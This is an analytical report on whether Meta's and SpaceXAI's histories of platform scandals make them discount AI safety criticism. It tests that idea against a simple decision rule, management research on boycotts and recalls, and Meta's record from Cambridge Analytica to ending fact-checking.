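# Past platform scandals and how Meta and X's owner respond to AI safety criticism

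## The hypothesis and the companies it concerns

Reputational inoculation is the hypothesis that a company that has survived many scandals expects less harm from the next criticism and so takes it less seriously. Two AI developers are natural test cases because both also own large social platforms. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram and develops the Llama and Muse models. SpaceXAI, called xAI until July 2026, owns X, formerly Twitter, and develops the chatbot Grok. Both companies' platforms had faced disputes over privacy, misinformation and moderation for years before AI safety researchers turned their attention to the owners. In this report, AI safety criticism means public criticism by researchers and safety organisations of how a developer tests, documents or limits its models, especially for severe risks such as help with making a biological weapon.

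Owning a platform may also matter because some of the audience may enjoy watching a company rebuff its critics. The defiance reward is whatever attention, loyalty or use the company or its leader gains from that. The opposite hypothesis to inoculation is sensitisation, which is that scandals make a company quicker to respond, at least to the kinds of criticism that hurt it before.

### Meta, X and xAI

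Mark Zuckerberg founded Facebook in 2004 and still runs the company, which took the name Meta in 2021 and earns nearly all its money from advertising. Its apps average 3.64 billion daily users, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 26% from a year earlier. Platform scandals do cost Meta substantial sums, but so far it can pay them. In August it agreed to an $18 billion settlement with 48 US states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health. According to Veiga, the related charge reduced third-quarter earnings by $9.89 billion, equal to about 15% of the quarter's revenue. Meta still made a profit of $9.86 billion, and its shares rose after hours.

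X's ownership history is more complicated. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X the next year. He founded xAI separately in 2023. According to SpaceX's share prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), xAI acquired X effective 28 March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI effective 2 February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that SpaceX listed on the stock exchange on 12 June and raised $75 billion. On 6 July, xAI announced its new name, SpaceXAI (Gizmodo, 2026).

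This chain complicates the hypothesis because Twitter's scandals and Grok began in different companies, and xAI had no platform of its own until March 2025. Anything xAI learned from X's troubles before then came through Musk, who controlled both companies. Mark Zuckerberg has run Meta through all of its scandals, so Meta is a cleaner test of whether a company learns from them.

SpaceX calls X a "foundational distribution and data engine" for its AI products. It counted about 550 million monthly users across X and Grok in March 2026, of whom 117 million used Grok's AI features. But the AI segment, which includes X, Grok and the data centres, brought in only $818 million of the group's $4.69 billion revenue in the first quarter of 2026, or about 17%. Starlink, the satellite internet service, and its associated offerings brought in $3.26 billion. An advertiser or user who leaves X in protest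 therefore affects only a small part of the parent company's revenue.

Trouble at X can still affect SpaceX's other businesses. In August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's assets in the country over X's alleged violations of the law, although SpaceX did not own X at the time. SpaceX warns investors that this could happen again.

### What the critics ask for

Much AI safety criticism is about documents such as system cards. A system card, or model card, is the report a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Cards have no single required format. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* quotes a researcher, Marks, who says developers should at minimum assess safety before release and write down what they find. A card is therefore little extra work for a company that has run the tests, but much more for one that has not.

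A frontier safety framework is a developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), for example, sets numerical thresholds for release. A system must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and it must lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure. Because xAI published these numbers, critics can dispute them, for instance by objecting that the second threshold is very lenient.

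California turned some of these practices into law with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers of the most capable models must publish a framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The act targets catastrophic risk. In the passage that xAI quotes, it defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, equal to about two minutes of Meta's revenue.

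In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but refusing to sign does not exempt a developer from the act. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainties, while Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, according to EM360Tech. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

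A concession is a change a company makes that critics asked for. It is documentary if it only adds published documents, and substantive if it changes what the company does. The difference matters because a company can publish a framework and still release models as it did before.

### The hypothesis as a decision rule

Suppose that a company changes course when

p × L > C + R

where p is the chance that criticism turns into real loss, L is the size of that loss, C is the cost of changing, and R is the defiance reward that the company gives up by conceding. The units are arbitrary. No one has measured these quantities for either company, and the numbers below only show how the rule works.

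| Situation | p | L | C | R | p × L | C + R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 | Concedes |
| Past scandals have lowered the expected chance of loss | 0.05 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 | Refuses |
| The audience rewards defiance | 0.2 | 100 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | Refuses |
| A weaker version of both | 0.12 | 100 | 10 | 5 | 12 | 15 | Refuses |

From the starting point, the company stops conceding once p falls below 0.1 or R rises above 10. In the last row, neither change would be enough alone. With p at 0.12 and no reward, the company would still concede (12 against 10), and with a reward of 5 and p at 0.2, it would also concede (20 against 15). Together, the two changes make it refuse. Both explanations can therefore apply at once, and a little of each may be enough to make a platform owner with a long record of scandal refuse.

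The rule assumes that conceding would avert the loss L. A company may learn from scandals to doubt that too. Zuckerberg's complaint that accepting too much blame was a "20-year mistake" seems to reflect this doubt more than a belief that criticism is harmless. If critics demand more after each apology, apologizing achieves little. Doubting that concessions work has the same effect in the calculation as a lower p, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which one explains a company's response.

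A lower p can also be reasonable. If nine of a company's ten past scandals did no lasting damage, its record supports expecting the same of the eleventh. That inference fails if the next criticism is of a different kind, for instance because it concerns a harm that no apology or settlement could repair.

In psychology, "inoculation" also means preparing people to resist persuasion. In the 1960s William McGuire found that people who had seen weakened arguments against a belief, along with rebuttals, were better at resisting later attacks on it. A company that discounts criticism, by contrast, may find the critics entirely persuasive and refuse anyway, because it expects no harm from refusing.

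### What would tell the explanations apart

Discounting predicts silence, because a company that expects no harm from a criticism and no gain from fighting it has little reason to draw more attention to it. A defiance reward predicts loud refusal, because the company gains the reward only if its audience sees it refuse. Musk's public insult to the advertisers who left X in 2023 is the obvious model. Sensitisation predicts a fast response, but only to familiar kinds of criticism. A platform company might respond quickly to criticism about child safety or privacy, but not to criticism about testing whether its AI helps with biological weapons.

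Small concessions provide a further test. If R is zero, a company should make almost any concession that requires very little of it, even when it expects little harm from refusing. With p at 0.05 and C at 1, the expected harm from refusing is 5 and the burden of conceding is 1, so the company publishes the document (assuming this would quiet the critics as well as a real change would). With a defiance reward of 15, it refuses, because conceding now means losing 16 in total. Refusing to publish a document that seems easy to produce therefore suggests defiance, unless the tests behind it do not exist and producing it would be harder than it looks.

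Tone is a weak guide by itself because a company can mock its critics in public and quietly do what they asked, keeping the reward and avoiding the loss. A loud refusal can also be aimed at people other than users. When Meta declined to sign the EU code, its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", as EM360Tech reports. His statement was at least as likely to please officials in Washington as it was to please Instagram users.

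The timing of responses over the years may be the best evidence. Under the inoculation hypothesis, companies learn from scandals to resist criticism, so their responses should weaken as scandals accumulate. But Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* (2025) reports that after the 2016 US election, Meta was "chastened by the criticism" and hired some 40,000 people for content moderation and related work. This early criticism seems to have made Meta more responsive. If Meta later became less responsive, the hypothesis needs an explanation for why later scandals had a different effect from the first ones.

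### Rival explanations

Several other explanations predict refusal without any lesson from past scandals.

*Founder control.* Zuckerberg holds about 61% of Meta's votes, according to ICCR (2026), a coalition of faith-based and other investors that draws the figure from public disclosures. He has only about 13% of the shares, according to PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported that Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before the listing, and AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026) put his share afterwards at more than 82%. Other shareholders bear most of Meta's losses but cannot remove Zuckerberg, who makes the decisions. If he gives an expected loss of 20 only a quarter of its weight, he acts as if it were 5, the same result that discounting gave in the example, but without any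 scandal. However, founder control does not easily explain change over time, because Zuckerberg already had a majority of the votes when Meta was hiring moderators after 2016.

Developers that sell to banks and hospitals have buyers who ask about safety, but Meta and SpaceX have few such customers. Meta sells mainly advertising, and an advertiser worried about what appears beside its brand may have no view on tests for bioweapons. SpaceX concedes that it has few AI customers compared with some competitors. One very large customer, the rival AI developer Anthropic, buys computing power instead. Axios puts that contract at $1.25 billion a month, which over a year is more than four times the AI segment's 2025 revenue. SpaceX's customer base may be changing. Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* describes the company's first model since the listing as a tool for coding and office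 work, pitched at business users. If customer pressure explains how companies respond to safety criticism, SpaceXAI should become more responsive as its sales to businesses grow, whatever its history.

The companies' leaders may never have shared their critics' concern. The decision rule has no term for a company that acts because it thinks its critics are right. Such a company would change course even if p were zero, and a company that merely disagrees with its critics can look inoculated. xAI's framework offers some support for this explanation, since the company calls loss-of-control scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify" there. The explanation fits Musk himself less well, because he signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

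Both companies also seem to think they have something to lose. The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reports that, before the listing, SpaceX told investors that inquiries into sexualised images made with Grok could lead to it losing access to some markets, as had happened before. Lawyers write such warnings to be exhaustive, so the warning is poor evidence of what Musk expects, but it does show that the company knew of the risk. Meta spent money in 2026 on an AI advert that, according to an expert quoted by Fortune (2026), evoked the company's original identity rather than its more recent reputation. This suggests that Meta cares about its reputation, although the advert was aimed at the public and not at safety researchers.

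No one in the press or on the forums where AI safety researchers write appears to have argued the full hypothesis, that surviving platform scandals taught these two companies to discount AI safety criticism. Parts of it have appeared in press reports. Platformer describes a company that once responded to criticism. 404 Media spoke to researchers of harmful content on Facebook, some of whom had switched fields after years of feeling ignored or being harassed by right-wing activists. Their departure suggests that p could also fall because critics give up, in which case the company would only need to learn that fewer people are contacting it.

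Testing these predictions against any episode requires knowing who criticised the company, what they asked for, what changed and when, and what other pressures favoured the same change. Those other pressures are the easiest to overlook. xAI last updated its framework on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, and states in it that the framework complies with the act. Researchers had by then been asking xAI for fuller safety documentation for months, so one cannot tell from the update alone whether their requests or the law prompted it.

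## How companies with a history of scandal respond to critics in other industries

Management researchers have studied boycotts, shareholder campaigns and product recalls for decades, and their work gives some idea of how a company with a bad record responds to its next critic. Some researchers measure how the public judges such a company, and others how the company behaves. Reputational inoculation is a claim about the company's behaviour, and public opinion is relevant only because it affects what the company can expect to lose.

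### Which boycotted companies concede

King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, studied boycotts reported in major US newspapers between 1990 and 2005 to test whether companies were more likely to concede if their sales or reputation had already fallen. Heavy media coverage made concession more likely, and this effect was stronger after a decline in reputation. Earlier falls in sales made no statistically significant difference, according to a summary by King's business school quoted in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. According to the same summary, 53 of the 144 companies (37%) conceded. Since most companies refused, a refusal alone is weak evidence that a company has learned anything from past scandals.

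King's result favours sensitisation, because companies whose reputations had recently declined were easier to influence. But he measured the decline in a company's reputation, not how low it was. For example, a company whose score has dropped from 80 to 60 may hurry to stop the fall, while one that has scored 30 for years may be used to its position. King's finding applies to the first kind of company, and the inoculation hypothesis is mainly about the second.

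King, who teaches at the Kellogg School of Management, says in the Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?* that the typical boycott "doesn't have much impact on sales revenue". He thinks boycotts work by threatening a company's image. Investors do react, however. Kellogg reports that share prices fell by half a percent on average after a boycott was announced, and by nearly 1% for each day of national print coverage. In *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011), King found that a good reputation protected the share price at first but also attracted more coverage, which then pushed the price down. If boycotts mainly threaten a company's image, a company that has stopped caring about its image has little reason to concede.

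### What repeated targeting does to a company

In *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, McDonnell, King and Soule (2015) studied what happens when activists target the same companies year after year. They followed 300 large US companies from 1993 to 2009 and found 210 boycotts, of which 22.4% ended in a concession. They put the rate in King's earlier sample at 25%, well below the 37% that the Kellogg figures imply. They also collected shareholder proposals on social issues submitted for a vote at annual meetings.

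A company can respond to a proposal in three ways. It can agree to the request, and the shareholders then withdraw the proposal. It can refuse but allow a vote. Or it can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, for permission to keep the proposal off the ballot. Let P be the number of proposals that a company agreed to in a year, N the number it tried to exclude, and V the total. Its receptivity is then

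(P² − PN) / V² if P is larger than N,

(PN − N²) / V² if N is larger than P,

and 0 if they are equal. The scale runs from −1, for a company that tried to exclude every proposal, to 1, for a company that agreed to them all. A company that agreed to two of four proposals, allowed a vote on one and tried to exclude one would score (4 − 2) / 16, or 0.125.

McDonnell and her co-authors expected criticism to work indirectly, by prompting companies to publish a social responsibility report or set up a board committee on the subject. Each additional boycott or proposal in a year was associated with about 16% higher odds of the company starting to publish a report the following year, and about 26% higher odds of it creating a committee. The evidence for reports is borderline, since the estimate is only 1.9 times its standard error.

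They then compared 121 companies that took one of these steps with 121 that were about as likely to take it but did not. The table shows the estimated changes in receptivity from the year before the step. Each figure for the companies that took a step is the sum of two published estimates.

| Years after the step | Companies that added a report or committee | Matched companies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
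| 1 | +0.085 | −0.147 | 0.232 |
| 2 | +0.041 | −0.113 | 0.154 |
| 3 | +0.120 | −0.108 | 0.228 |
| 4 | +0.076 | −0.136 | 0.212 |

In three of the four comparisons, most of the difference came from the matched companies becoming less receptive. The matching took account of how often activists had targeted each company, so criticism alone does not seem to have made companies more receptive. Across the whole sample, the correlation between the number of challenges and receptivity was −0.01. Inoculation could explain the matched companies' decline, but so could a general trend towards resistance.

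McDonnell and colleagues attribute the difference to what reports and committees do inside a company. The staff who write a report have to pay attention to social issues, and outsiders can use the report to press for more. Directors on a committee can be blamed if something goes wrong, which gives them their own reason to act. A company may therefore create reports and committees to defend its image and end up giving its critics more influence.

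Nike is their main example. For years activists accused the company of using sweatshop labour, and it resisted. After protests at more than 40 universities in the late 1990s, it adopted a code of conduct for its factories and audited them over 600 times in the next five years. In 2001 it began publishing a responsibility report and set up a board committee. On this account, Nike's long experience of criticism eventually made it more responsive, but only after critics had begun to threaten its contracts with universities.

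Companies in this study that added a report or committee did not improve their social responsibility ratings relative to the matched companies. Publishing a report did lead to more agreements with shareholders, but agreeing to a proposal may itself involve only further disclosure.

Resistance did not stop the criticism, either. Companies with negative receptivity scores averaged 1.46 social proposals and 0.22 boycotts a year, compared with 0.63 and 0.08 for companies with positive scores. *Taking Aim* (McDonnell, Soule and King, 2017) argues that activists prefer targets at either extreme and tend to leave neutral companies alone. A long record of criticism can therefore result partly from how a company responds, which makes it harder to treat the record as the cause of the response.

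Receptive companies may also become less receptive over time. McDonnell and colleagues mention evidence that companies had begun excluding more shareholder proposals by 2008, and suggest that openness may have attracted more proposals than some companies wanted. That explanation resembles Zuckerberg's apparent view that accepting blame only encourages further demands. Their study cannot show what happens when a company drops its report or committee, because no company in the sample did so.

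### Car recalls and the cost of a good name

The research that best supports the idea that a company with a bad reputation has less to lose comes from the car industry. In *The Liability of Good Reputation*, Rhee and Haunschild (2006) compared market reactions to US recalls from 1975 to 1999. Carmakers with better reputations suffered a larger penalty, possibly because a good reputation raises expectations that a recall then disappoints. The penalty was smaller for specialist makers and for those with few equally reputable substitutes.

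This implies that a carmaker with a poor reputation loses less from a recall because buyers expected less of it. L in the decision rule is then smaller, so the company has less reason to change even if criticism is as likely as ever to cause a loss. But the result describes how buyers react, so it supports inoculation only if carmakers with poor reputations also take recalls less seriously.

Rhee (2009) tested a closely related question in *Does Reputation Contribute to Reducing Organizational Errors?*, using data on 46 carmakers and 1,853 recalls. The study measured each maker's reputation for quality by owners' reports of problems. Carmakers with middling reputations did worst. Compared with makers of average reputation, the predicted rate of severe recalls in the following year was about 13% lower for makers one standard deviation below average and about 16% lower for those one standard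 deviation above, after adjusting for earlier recalls and other factors.

Rhee's explanation is that carmakers with poor reputations and those with good ones have different reasons to try harder. Those with poor reputations see that they are behind their rivals, while those with good reputations compare themselves with their own past and have more to protect. Makers in the middle feel less of either pressure. Managers at Buick, Ford, Hyundai and Toyota told Rhee that almost any carmaker had the money and skill to prevent recalls, which suggests that the differences came from how much attention makers paid to defects. This is evidence against inoculation, since makers with poor reputations seem to have paid more attention than those in the middle.

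Recalls are an imperfect measure of effort, though, because a carmaker can have fewer of them either by making fewer defective cars or by being slower to admit defects. *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* (Astvansh, Wang and Wei, 2022) shows that managers have some discretion over recalls. News coverage affected severe voluntary recalls but not involuntary ones, and the volume of news mattered less for manufacturers whose products the media rated well. Like King's findings on boycotts, this suggests that companies with weaker reputations can be more responsive to coverage.

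Newer research also distinguishes a company's reputation from its products' reputations. *Firm/product reputation and new-product recalls* (Majid and Rhee, 2018) found that the two can have contrasting effects. This could matter for Meta, because people who distrust the company may still like Instagram.

### How the public judges a company with a record

Experiments suggest that past crises make a new one more damaging to a company's reputation. The communication researchers Timothy Coombs and Sherry Holladay gave participants accounts of a crisis along with information about the company's record. When the record was bad, participants blamed the company more for the new crisis and thought less of the company. Companies with a good record fared little better than those with no record. Coombs and Holladay called the harm from a bad record the Velcro effect, because a bad record makes further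 damage stick.

Whether a company's past crisis was of the same type as its present one may matter. In *Examining the Effect of Crisis History and Crisis Communication Strategies*, Huang tested 160 students on past crises of the same type and of a different type. She advises companies to point out when the types differ, so that people are less likely to assign them extra blame. If this is right, Meta's privacy scandals should add more to the blame it gets for another privacy failure than for failing to test for bioweapons risk.

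Already low opinions of a company can also fall further. The Institute for Public Relations describes two experiments on how certain people are of their views. People who were sure that a company was good defended it against bad news. Among those who were less sure, a good opinion backfired because they felt the company had let them down. The second experiment used companies that were already doing poorly, and participants who were certain of their low opinion lowered it more in some conditions.

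These findings do not necessarily contradict Rhee and Haunschild, because blame and market losses are different things. Someone who already distrusts a company may blame it fully for a new scandal without buying less from it, because they stopped buying years ago. The customers who stayed through earlier scandals are probably those who mind least. Public blame could therefore rise with every scandal while the resulting losses shrink, and a company that watches its revenue would learn to discount criticism even as surveys of its reputation got worse.

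Investors can give companies the same lesson. *Well Known or Well Liked?* (2017) recounts how shares in Tesla, Musk's car company, fell by about 30% after a video showed one of its cars on fire, then reached new highs within months. Tesla is only one case, and the study uses it to illustrate how a good reputation can protect a company. Still, executives who have seen such a large loss reversed so quickly might reasonably expect to recover from the next one just as fast.

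Research on scandal fatigue, the idea that people react less as scandals accumulate, is mainly about politics. Staffan Kumlin and Peter Esaiasson (2012) studied Western European elections from 1977 to 2007 and found that scandals did less damage to satisfaction with democracy as they became more common. This lends some support to a falling p, but the study covers voters judging a political system, not customers judging a company. The laboratory experiments are poorly suited to detecting fatigue because participants usually read about one or two past crises in a single sitting, whereas Facebook's users have lived through years of them.

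Stigmatised industries offer a tougher test, since arms makers have had hostile critics for generations and sell little to the general public. Jean-Philippe Vergne (2012) found that arms makers attracted less disapproval when they also did business in other industries. He and Rodolphe Durand later found that companies were more likely to sell off arms businesses after the media attacked them or their peers. Long exposure to criticism had evidently not made these companies indifferent. They responded by quietly leaving the business, which anyone watching only for public concessions could easily miss.

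### What this predicts for a technology company

How a company responds to critics after a scandal seems to depend on its circumstances, and the research gives little support to a general rule that scandal makes companies stop listening. A technology company is likely to be most responsive when a criticism gets heavy coverage soon after its reputation has fallen. It has more reason to discount the next complaint if its reputation has been low but steady for years and its users and advertisers have stayed. It is likely to become more open to critics if it gives staff and directors formal responsibility for the issue, and may become less open if it does not.

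For AI safety criticism, media coverage may matter more than the company's history. The companies King studied conceded more often when press coverage was heavy, but a dispute over the contents of a system card may interest only a few hundred specialists. A company with no history of scandal could ignore it just as easily. To establish that past scandals inoculated Meta or SpaceXAI against criticism, researchers would have to show that either company conceded less than other developers when coverage was similar.

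The boycott studies also leave out most criticism. King counted only boycotts that national newspapers reported, so his figures omit complaints that companies ignored and newspapers never covered. Many AI safety complaints never go beyond researchers' posts, so the concession rates of 22% to 37% are probably too high a benchmark for them.

Consumers can withhold their money, and advertisers can do so on a larger scale, as in the 2020 boycott of Facebook. Safety researchers are too few to matter as customers, but they can still influence a company if its employees, regulators, journalists or business customers take up their complaints. A car recall concerns a defect that an owner or regulator can identify, while much AI safety criticism concerns a disaster that may never happen. A developer that skips a test can go for years without visible harm and may then conclude that the test was unnecessary.

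The companies in these studies also differed from Meta and SpaceX. McDonnell and colleagues included only companies founded before 1990, which excludes both. Their explanation relies partly on independent directors who can act on critics' concerns. At Meta and SpaceX, directors serve under a founder who holds a majority of the votes, so a safety committee could produce reports for years without gaining the power to delay a release.

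## Meta's platform scandals from Cambridge Analytica to the end of fact-checking

In 2018 Facebook, as Meta was then called, apologised to its critics and hired many people to deal with their complaints. By late 2021 its spokesman said on the record that it would not apologise for work that others had mischaracterised. Five episodes between 2018 and 2025 could have led the company to discount critics, though the damage from each is less clear than the familiar story of a company that always recovers suggests.

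### Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a data firm that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. *Here's Why Facebook Just Gained $21 Billion in Value* (Shen, 2018) puts the total at about 87 million.

Zuckerberg apologised repeatedly and testified before Congress, and the company limited what app developers could see. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) found his tone in one interview very familiar from earlier failures. Later that year, CJR's *Facebook's instinct to deny, then apologize is baked into its DNA* (2018) argued that the apologies tended to follow denials.

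Facebook's shares fell about 6% on the first trading day after the news, taking $35 billion off the company's value (Shen, 2018, *Why Facebook Suddenly Shed $35 Billion in Value*). They had closed at $185.09 before the news and fell as low as $149.02 ten days later, but had fully recovered by 10 May (Bloomberg, 2018, *Facebook Shares Recover From Cambridge Analytica Scandal*). Asked in April about the #DeleteFacebook campaign, Zuckerberg said he had seen no "meaningful impact" but "it's not good", according to FactSet. First-quarter revenue rose 49%, but the quarter ended two weeks after the story broke, too soon for much damage to show.

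The recovery did not last. In July, Facebook reported its slowest user growth since 2011 and missed its revenue forecast, according to The Verge Today (2018). Fortune (2019) reported that the shares then fell by a third, from $217.50 in mid-July to $144.47 in late January. A year after the scandal, they stood at $165.98, about 10% below their pre-scandal price.

Some of that fall probably reflected Facebook's spending in response. Facebook (2019) reported that its headcount grew 36% in a year. Excluding a large legal charge, costs grew about 34%, while revenue grew 26%. No one can cleanly separate the effect of the scandal from the effects of the new spending and the ordinary slowing of a very large company. An executive could have concluded from the same share price either that Facebook had survived easily or that it had been badly hurt.

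### The $5 billion settlement

The legal charge was for a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator. The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook had violated a 2012 order by deceiving users about who could see their data. Facebook had let app developers collect data about users' friends, even friends who had chosen the most restrictive sharing settings. In April 2014 it announced that it would stop, but according to the FTC it kept allowing this for some apps until at least June 2018.

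Facebook agreed in July 2019 to pay a $5 billion privacy penalty, almost 20 times the largest previous one anywhere and about 9% of its 2018 revenue. When the company had disclosed in April that it expected to pay between $3 billion and $5 billion, its shares rose about 6%, adding roughly $40 billion in value, according to Euronews (2019). The gain was eight times the eventual fine, but Facebook also published good results that day, and investors may have been relieved to have an estimate of the fine.

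The first-quarter charge of $3 billion halved profit to $2.4 billion. A year later, Facebook (2020) reported that profit had doubled to $4.9 billion, but only because the charge was not repeated. Excluding the earlier charge, profit would have fallen by about 10%.

Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Chopra, argued in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019) that the violations followed directly from a business built on behavioural advertising. He later wrote in *Lessons from the FTC's Facebook Saga* (The Regulatory Review, 2022) that the settlement had not changed the company's financial incentives.

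The order changed how Facebook made decisions about privacy. It required an independent privacy committee on the board, and compliance officers whom only that committee could remove. Zuckerberg also had to certify every quarter that the company was complying, with civil and criminal penalties for a false certification. McDonnell and her colleagues found that companies with board committees of this kind became more receptive to activists than similar companies without them. But the committee covered only privacy, and the order gave no one similar power over hate speech or, later, AI models.

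### The advertiser boycott of 2020

In June 2020 civil rights groups asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook for a month because it tolerated hate speech. KQED reported that nearly 1,000 advertisers joined the campaign, Stop Hate for Profit. One of the campaign's ten demands was that Facebook have a top executive with a background in civil rights (Fortune, 2020).

Zuckerberg told staff that the advertisers would be back "soon enough" and that he would not change policy "because of a threat to a small percent of our revenue". Clayton (2020) reported the leaked remarks for the BBC in *Zuckerberg*, and Facebook confirmed them. They are the most direct evidence that Meta's leader expected little harm from a particular criticism. He made them at a private meeting, so he was probably not performing for users who like defiance.

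He seems to have been right about the money. Facebook's shares fell about 8% on 26 June, when Unilever joined the advertisers pulling back, but revenue still grew 22% in the quarter that included the July boycott. A year later, the company's market value passed $1 trillion for the first time.

Facebook made some concessions anyway. Axios' *As boycott grows, Facebook juggles rights groups and advertisers* (2020) described small changes meant to placate activists and gain time, and reported that Facebook had long been discussing the changes the campaign wanted. A meeting with Zuckerberg disappointed the organisers. In January 2021 Facebook hired a vice-president for civil rights, partly meeting their demand for a top executive. A company that gained nothing from defying its critics would probably behave this way, making easy concessions and refusing the rest.

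### Fewer apologies, and Frances Haugen's documents

Facebook seems to have decided in January 2021 to apologise less. That September, The New York Times reported, in an article carried by the NZ Herald, that Facebook's communications team had discussed how executives could be less conciliatory and had settled on fewer apologies. Two people with knowledge of the plan described it, and six current and former employees said that executives had decided to go on the offensive. The executives had concluded that years of apologies had won them few supporters. Some also thought that Facebook attracted more scrutiny than Google or Twitter because it apologised and gave outsiders access to its data.

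A spokesman denied that the approach had changed, but the company's conduct that year was more consistent with the report. After President Biden said in July that vaccine misinformation on the platform was "killing people", a Facebook vice-president replied that the White House had missed its own vaccination target. Facebook also broke up the team behind CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics used to see which posts were popular. It then disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political adverts, citing its privacy obligations under an FTC order. The FTC rebuked Facebook for using the order as an excuse.

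Within months, Frances Haugen, a former product manager, tested the new approach by giving thousands of internal documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the press. She alleged that Facebook's leaders had repeatedly put its image and profits ahead of the public good (Michigan Public, 2021). Some of the most damaging documents were the company's own research on how Instagram affected teenagers.

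Zuckerberg's reply contained no apology to the whistleblower or to the users concerned. In *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*, he asked why Facebook had built a leading research programme if it wanted to ignore research. On an earnings call that month, he said that "polarization started rising in the U.S. before I was born" (Fortune, 2021).

*Facebook's pushback*, the Wall Street Journal's account of the response, republished by Fox Business, supports the earlier report about apologies. Former executives said Zuckerberg had told employees not to apologise. Spokesman Andy Stone said on the record, "When our work is being mischaracterized, we're not going to apologize." Lobbyists told Republicans that Haugen was helping Democrats, and warned Democratic staff that Republicans were angry about a Facebook moderation decision. People familiar with these contacts said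 the aim was to stop the two parties from uniting behind new laws. Managers restricted access to research on sensitive topics, and company lawyers began to review it.

By December the stock had fallen about 9% since the first article, the proportion of staff who reported optimism had dropped 10 percentage points, and more than half a dozen senior people had left or said they would leave. Congress had held four hearings. Zuckerberg wanted an even more forceful response than the one the company gave, while Nick Clegg, its head of global affairs, was among those urging restraint.

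### The "20-year mistake"

Zuckerberg explained his thinking on stage in September 2024, in Acquired's *The Mark Zuckerberg Interview* (2024). He opened by joking that he would have to apologise later for what he was about to say, then added, "I don't apologize anymore." When a host asked which criticism of the company he considered most legitimate, he said that Facebook had got many things wrong, but the failing he chose to discuss was accepting too much blame.

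Zuckerberg said that almost every month before 2016 brought goodwill, and that for a long period after that year's election, no month did. He treated this as a corporate crisis, in which a company should take responsibility for the problem and fix it even if it is only partly at fault. He now thinks it was a political crisis. In his view, some critics had identified a problem in good faith and wanted it fixed, but others were "just looking for someone to blame". He said that taking responsibility encouraged the second group, whose attitude he described as "let me kick you for more stuff". He called Facebook's troubled stock market debut a year-and-a-half mistake, and guessed that the political miscalculation was a 20-year mistake from which the brand would need about another ten years to recover.

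The decision rule in the first section assumed that conceding averts the loss, which Zuckerberg doubts. To allow for that doubt, let p₁ be the chance of loss if the company refuses and p₂ the chance if it concedes. The company then concedes only when

(p₁ − p₂) × L > C + R

Suppose L is 100, C is 10 and R is 0. If conceding cuts the chance of loss from 0.2 to 0.15, it reduces the expected loss by 5 but costs 10, so the company refuses. If conceding raises the chance to 0.25 because critics return with new demands, the company should refuse even if the change itself costs nothing.

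Zuckerberg's diagnosis may be wrong. Newton points out in *Mark Zuckerberg's 20-year mistake* that after years of hearings Congress had not passed any national law to regulate the big technology companies. Newton treats this as an escape from accountability, but the apologies and safety spending may have helped to prevent such laws, and Zuckerberg cannot observe any laws they prevented. Refusing to apologise in 2021 did not quieten the critics either.

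He also didn't explain how to tell good-faith critics from the others, beyond saying that unfounded allegations deserve firmer resistance. Since the company is "not super credible" when it clears itself, he wants independent academics to do more research before accusations arrive, which suggests he still cares what critics say. He also apologized at least once after 2021. In January 2024, he stood up at a Senate hearing and told parents who blamed social media for their children's deaths that he was sorry for what they had been through.

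### The end of fact-checking

On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would stop paying outside fact-checkers in the United States. Users would instead add notes to misleading posts, as they do on X. Meta also loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender, and stopped searching automatically for less serious violations. Zuckerberg conceded that Meta would catch less of the harmful material, but said it would also remove fewer innocent posts.

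Meta was responding to conservatives, who had accused it of censorship for years. It gave them much of what they wanted and ignored the objections of fact-checkers and civil rights groups. If Meta had learned to discount all criticism, it would have had no reason to make these concessions.

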